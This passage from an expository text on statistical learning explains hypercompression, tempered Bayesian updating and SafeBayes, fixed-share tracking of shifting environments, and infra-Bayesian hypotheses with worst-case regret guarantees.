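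Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because a lower logarithmic loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. It can also help check the hypothesis class. If the learner's prior and hypotheses were right, the mixture would beat a hypothesis drawn from the prior by K nats or more with probability at most e⁻ᴷ. In one of their runs, an event with probability below e⁻³⁰ (about 1 in 10 trillion) under those assumptions had occurred after about 90 data points.

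Hypercompression requires a class whose mixtures can differ from all of its members. For instance, an equal mixture of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins gives the correct probability for each flip of a fair coin, while each coin alone is far off. If the class contained every coin between 0.2 and 0.8, it would already include the fair coin, and averaging could not improve on the best member.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

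The repair is to learn more slowly from each observation. A *tempered* posterior raises the likelihood to a power s between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) · ν(h)ˢ.

With s = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with s = 0 the weights never change. In the example with the 0.2 and 0.6 coins, s = 0.4 makes 50 flips count as 20, so the odds are about 58 to 1 instead of 25,000 to 1. For the noisy predictors in the weighted majority algorithm, tempering replaces the penalty factor β with βˢ, so with s = 0.4 a factor of 1/19 becomes about 0.31. A designer can thus choose how strongly to down-weight a hypothesis after an error, instead of having only deletion and Bayes' rule as options. A deterministic hypothesis still loses all its weight after one error, because 0 raised to any positive power is 0.

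The coins also show why a lower power helps. When the true source μ is in the class, the likelihood ratio of a false hypothesis to μ does not grow on average, which is why Doob's inequality protects μ from deletion. The false 0.6 coin has less protection. Each 1 multiplies the likelihood ratio of the 0.2 coin to the 0.6 coin by 1/3, and each 0 multiplies it by 2. Under a fair coin the average factor is 7/6, so the ratio grows on average, even though it shrinks in most long runs. If we raise the ratio to the power s, the average factor is

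½ · (1/3)ˢ + ½ · 2ˢ.

At s = 0.5, each toss multiplies the tempered ratio by about 0.996 on average, so the ratio no longer grows on average and Doob's inequality applies again. The protection is still weaker than for a true hypothesis. If the 0.6 coin were the source, the chance that the 0.2 coin ever reached 1,000 times its likelihood would be at most 0.1%, compared with about 2.7% if the source were a fair coin. A rule that permanently deletes hypotheses therefore needs a lower threshold if every hypothesis in the class may be false.

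Grünwald and van Ommen prove a general version of this argument for their regression problem. If s is small enough, tempered updating gives the same weights as ordinary Bayesian updating on a modified set of hypotheses. The modified version of the best hypothesis is exactly the true source, so theorems that assume the true source is among the hypotheses apply again. Making s smaller than necessary only slows learning.

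The right value of s depends on the unknown source. Bayesian methods fail to find it because they favor a low logarithmic loss of the mixture, which hypercompression produces. Grünwald and van Ommen's *SafeBayes* algorithm tries 25 values, from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected loss of a single hypothesis drawn from the tempered posterior. It then picks the value with the lowest total. This total can be low only if most of the weight is on hypotheses that predict well individually.

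In the polynomial experiment with 100 points, SafeBayes chose s ≈ 0.4 and gave a nearly flat curve. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points to reach a given error as it did when the noise assumption was correct. This is about as good as could be expected, since half of the points carried almost no information. With the correct noise assumption, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

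These experiments cannot prove that standard Bayes would fail forever with infinitely many variables, and Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose difficult data. They cite later work in which SafeBayes did substantially better on several real data sets, so the problem also occurs outside artificial data. They also acknowledge, in the *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"*, that tempering cannot solve every problem of misspecification.

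### Returning weight to the losers

A class can also be false because the environment changes, so that each hypothesis is right only for a time. Suppose a source produces 500 ones and then switches to zeros, and a learner has two hypotheses, "always 1" and "always 0", each with an assumed error rate of 5%. Every 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 19. The odds reach 19⁵⁰⁰ to 1 by the switch, and the learner needs 500 zeros to bring them back to even. Tempering does not shorten this delay, because it slows the loss and recovery of weight equally.

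Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solve the problem by returning some weight to the losers. In their *fixed-share* algorithm, each of the N hypotheses gives away a fraction α of its weight after every Bayesian update, in equal parts to the others:

w′(ν) = (1 − α) · w(ν) + α · (1 − w(ν))/(N − 1).

With α = 0.001, the weight of "always 0" never falls below about 0.001 in the example, and it becomes the largest weight at the third zero after the switch. If the source had never changed, sharing would have added only about 1 nat of loss per 1,000 steps.

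Sharing weight among hypotheses also makes deletion temporary. If a faulty sensor reading eliminates a deterministic hypothesis, the hypothesis regains a little weight in the same step and can recover as others make wrong predictions. The learner is left with no hypotheses only if a single observation contradicts all of them.

We can derive a loss bound by treating fixed share as a Bayesian mixture over schedules, which specify the hypothesis to follow at each step. A schedule with k changes in T steps has a prior weight of

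(1/N) · (α/(N − 1))ᵏ · (1 − α)ᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵏ.

By dominance, the algorithm's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the best such schedule by at most

ln N + k ln(N − 1) + k ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α)).

For 1,024 hypotheses, 1,000 steps, three changes and α = 0.003, the limit is about 48 nats. If α is close to k/T, the excess grows roughly as k log N + k log(T/k). Herbster and Warmuth also have an algorithm for losses of at most 1 per step. Its bound replaces T with the loss of the best schedule, so a long sequence adds nothing to the bound if that schedule predicts it well.

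The designer may not know how often the environment will change. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* gives a method that tunes α automatically. The extra loss is the same as for learning the bias of a coin, which for the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator is at most about 4 nats over 1,000 flips. The method needs memory proportional to N times T.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the environment

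Suppose every second bit of a sequence is 1 and the bits in between follow no computable pattern. No program generates the whole sequence, but a person would soon notice the regular 1s. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that Solomonoff's predictor also learns to predict them if it rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, but can fail if it doesn't. They left open whether the predictor would still succeed if each regular bit were 1 only with some fixed probability.

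In *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis can consist of such a rule alone. Each hypothesis gives a set of distributions over the next observation instead of a single one, and the environment may use any member of the set at each step. The set must be closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that pressing a button gives a reward of 1 with probability between 0.3 and 0.6. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected reward over the set, so it values the button at 0.3. Wyeth and Hutter's cautious agent treats missing probability in the same way.

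Updating a hypothesis that allows several distributions takes some care. Suppose a light turns red or green. After green, the agent gets a reward of 1. After red, it can take a sure reward of 0.4 or bet for a reward of 1. The hypothesis allows two distributions, A and B, and their mixtures. Under A, red has a probability of 0.1 and the bet always loses. Under B, red has a probability of 0.9 and the bet wins 80% of the time.

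| Plan for red | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Bet | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Before seeing the light, the agent therefore plans to bet. If it applied Bayes' rule to A and B separately after seeing red, the bet would be worth 0 under A and 0.8 under B. The bet's worst case would be 0, so the agent would abandon its plan and take the 0.4.

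The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal by keeping, for each distribution, both the probability it gave to what happened and the reward it would have contributed in the histories that did not happen. Distribution A made red unlikely and would mostly have led to the good outcome after green, so the agent does not have to guard against A. The update then rescales the worst cases so that getting nothing after red is worth 0 and a sure reward of 1 is worth 1. On that scale, the sure reward is worth 0.4 and the bet is worth 0.8. If the set contains only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

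An agent can hold many infra-Bayesian hypotheses with prior weights. Its regret under a hypothesis is the highest worst-case reward any policy could achieve minus the worst-case reward of its own policy. For finite-state classes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, some learning method makes average regret approach zero under every hypothesis as the agent becomes more patient. If the real environment stays within one hypothesis's set of environments, the agent eventually does about as well as the best guarantee for that set, even without a complete description of the environment.

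Such a guarantee can still permit foolish behaviour when the environment is more favourable than the worst case. Suppose each observed 0 adds a loss of 3 and a certain pointless action adds a loss of 1. A flawed learner behaves sensibly unless the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, in which case it keeps taking the pointless action. Under a hypothesis that allows any observations, the worst case is all zeros, with a loss of 3 per step. When the observations alternate, the flawed learner's average loss is only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per step, so the flaw does not affect the worst case and adds no regret. If the class also contains the hypothesis "every second bit is 1", the worst-case average loss under that hypothesis is 1.5 per step for a sensible learner and 2.5 for the flawed one, so low regret rules out the flaw.

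Ordinary hypotheses have the same weakness, since a class of biased coins gives long alternating sequences almost no probability. But an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can rule out a flaw without describing the sequence exactly. Consider a sequence with a 1 at every step whose number is divisible by a square above 1 (4, 8, 9, 12 and so on) and a 0 at every other step. No finite-state machine produces it. The hypothesis "1 at every multiple of 4 or 9, anything elsewhere" covers most of the pattern and gives a sensible learner a worst-case loss of 2 per step. A learner that took the pointless action throughout this sequence would lose about 2.8 per step and so have high regret.

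To exclude foolish behaviour in general, the class needs hypotheses that account for most of what goes well in the environment. Without them, the theorem does not rule out that, after a run of unexplained good luck, an agent will touch a stove it knows will burn it. A hypothesis that limits the average loss from everything else would not solve this, because it must specify a period for the average. An environment with ever longer runs of good and bad luck would violate the limit for any fixed period. If the period were the agent's whole lifetime, the agent could not test the hypothesis in time to use the result.
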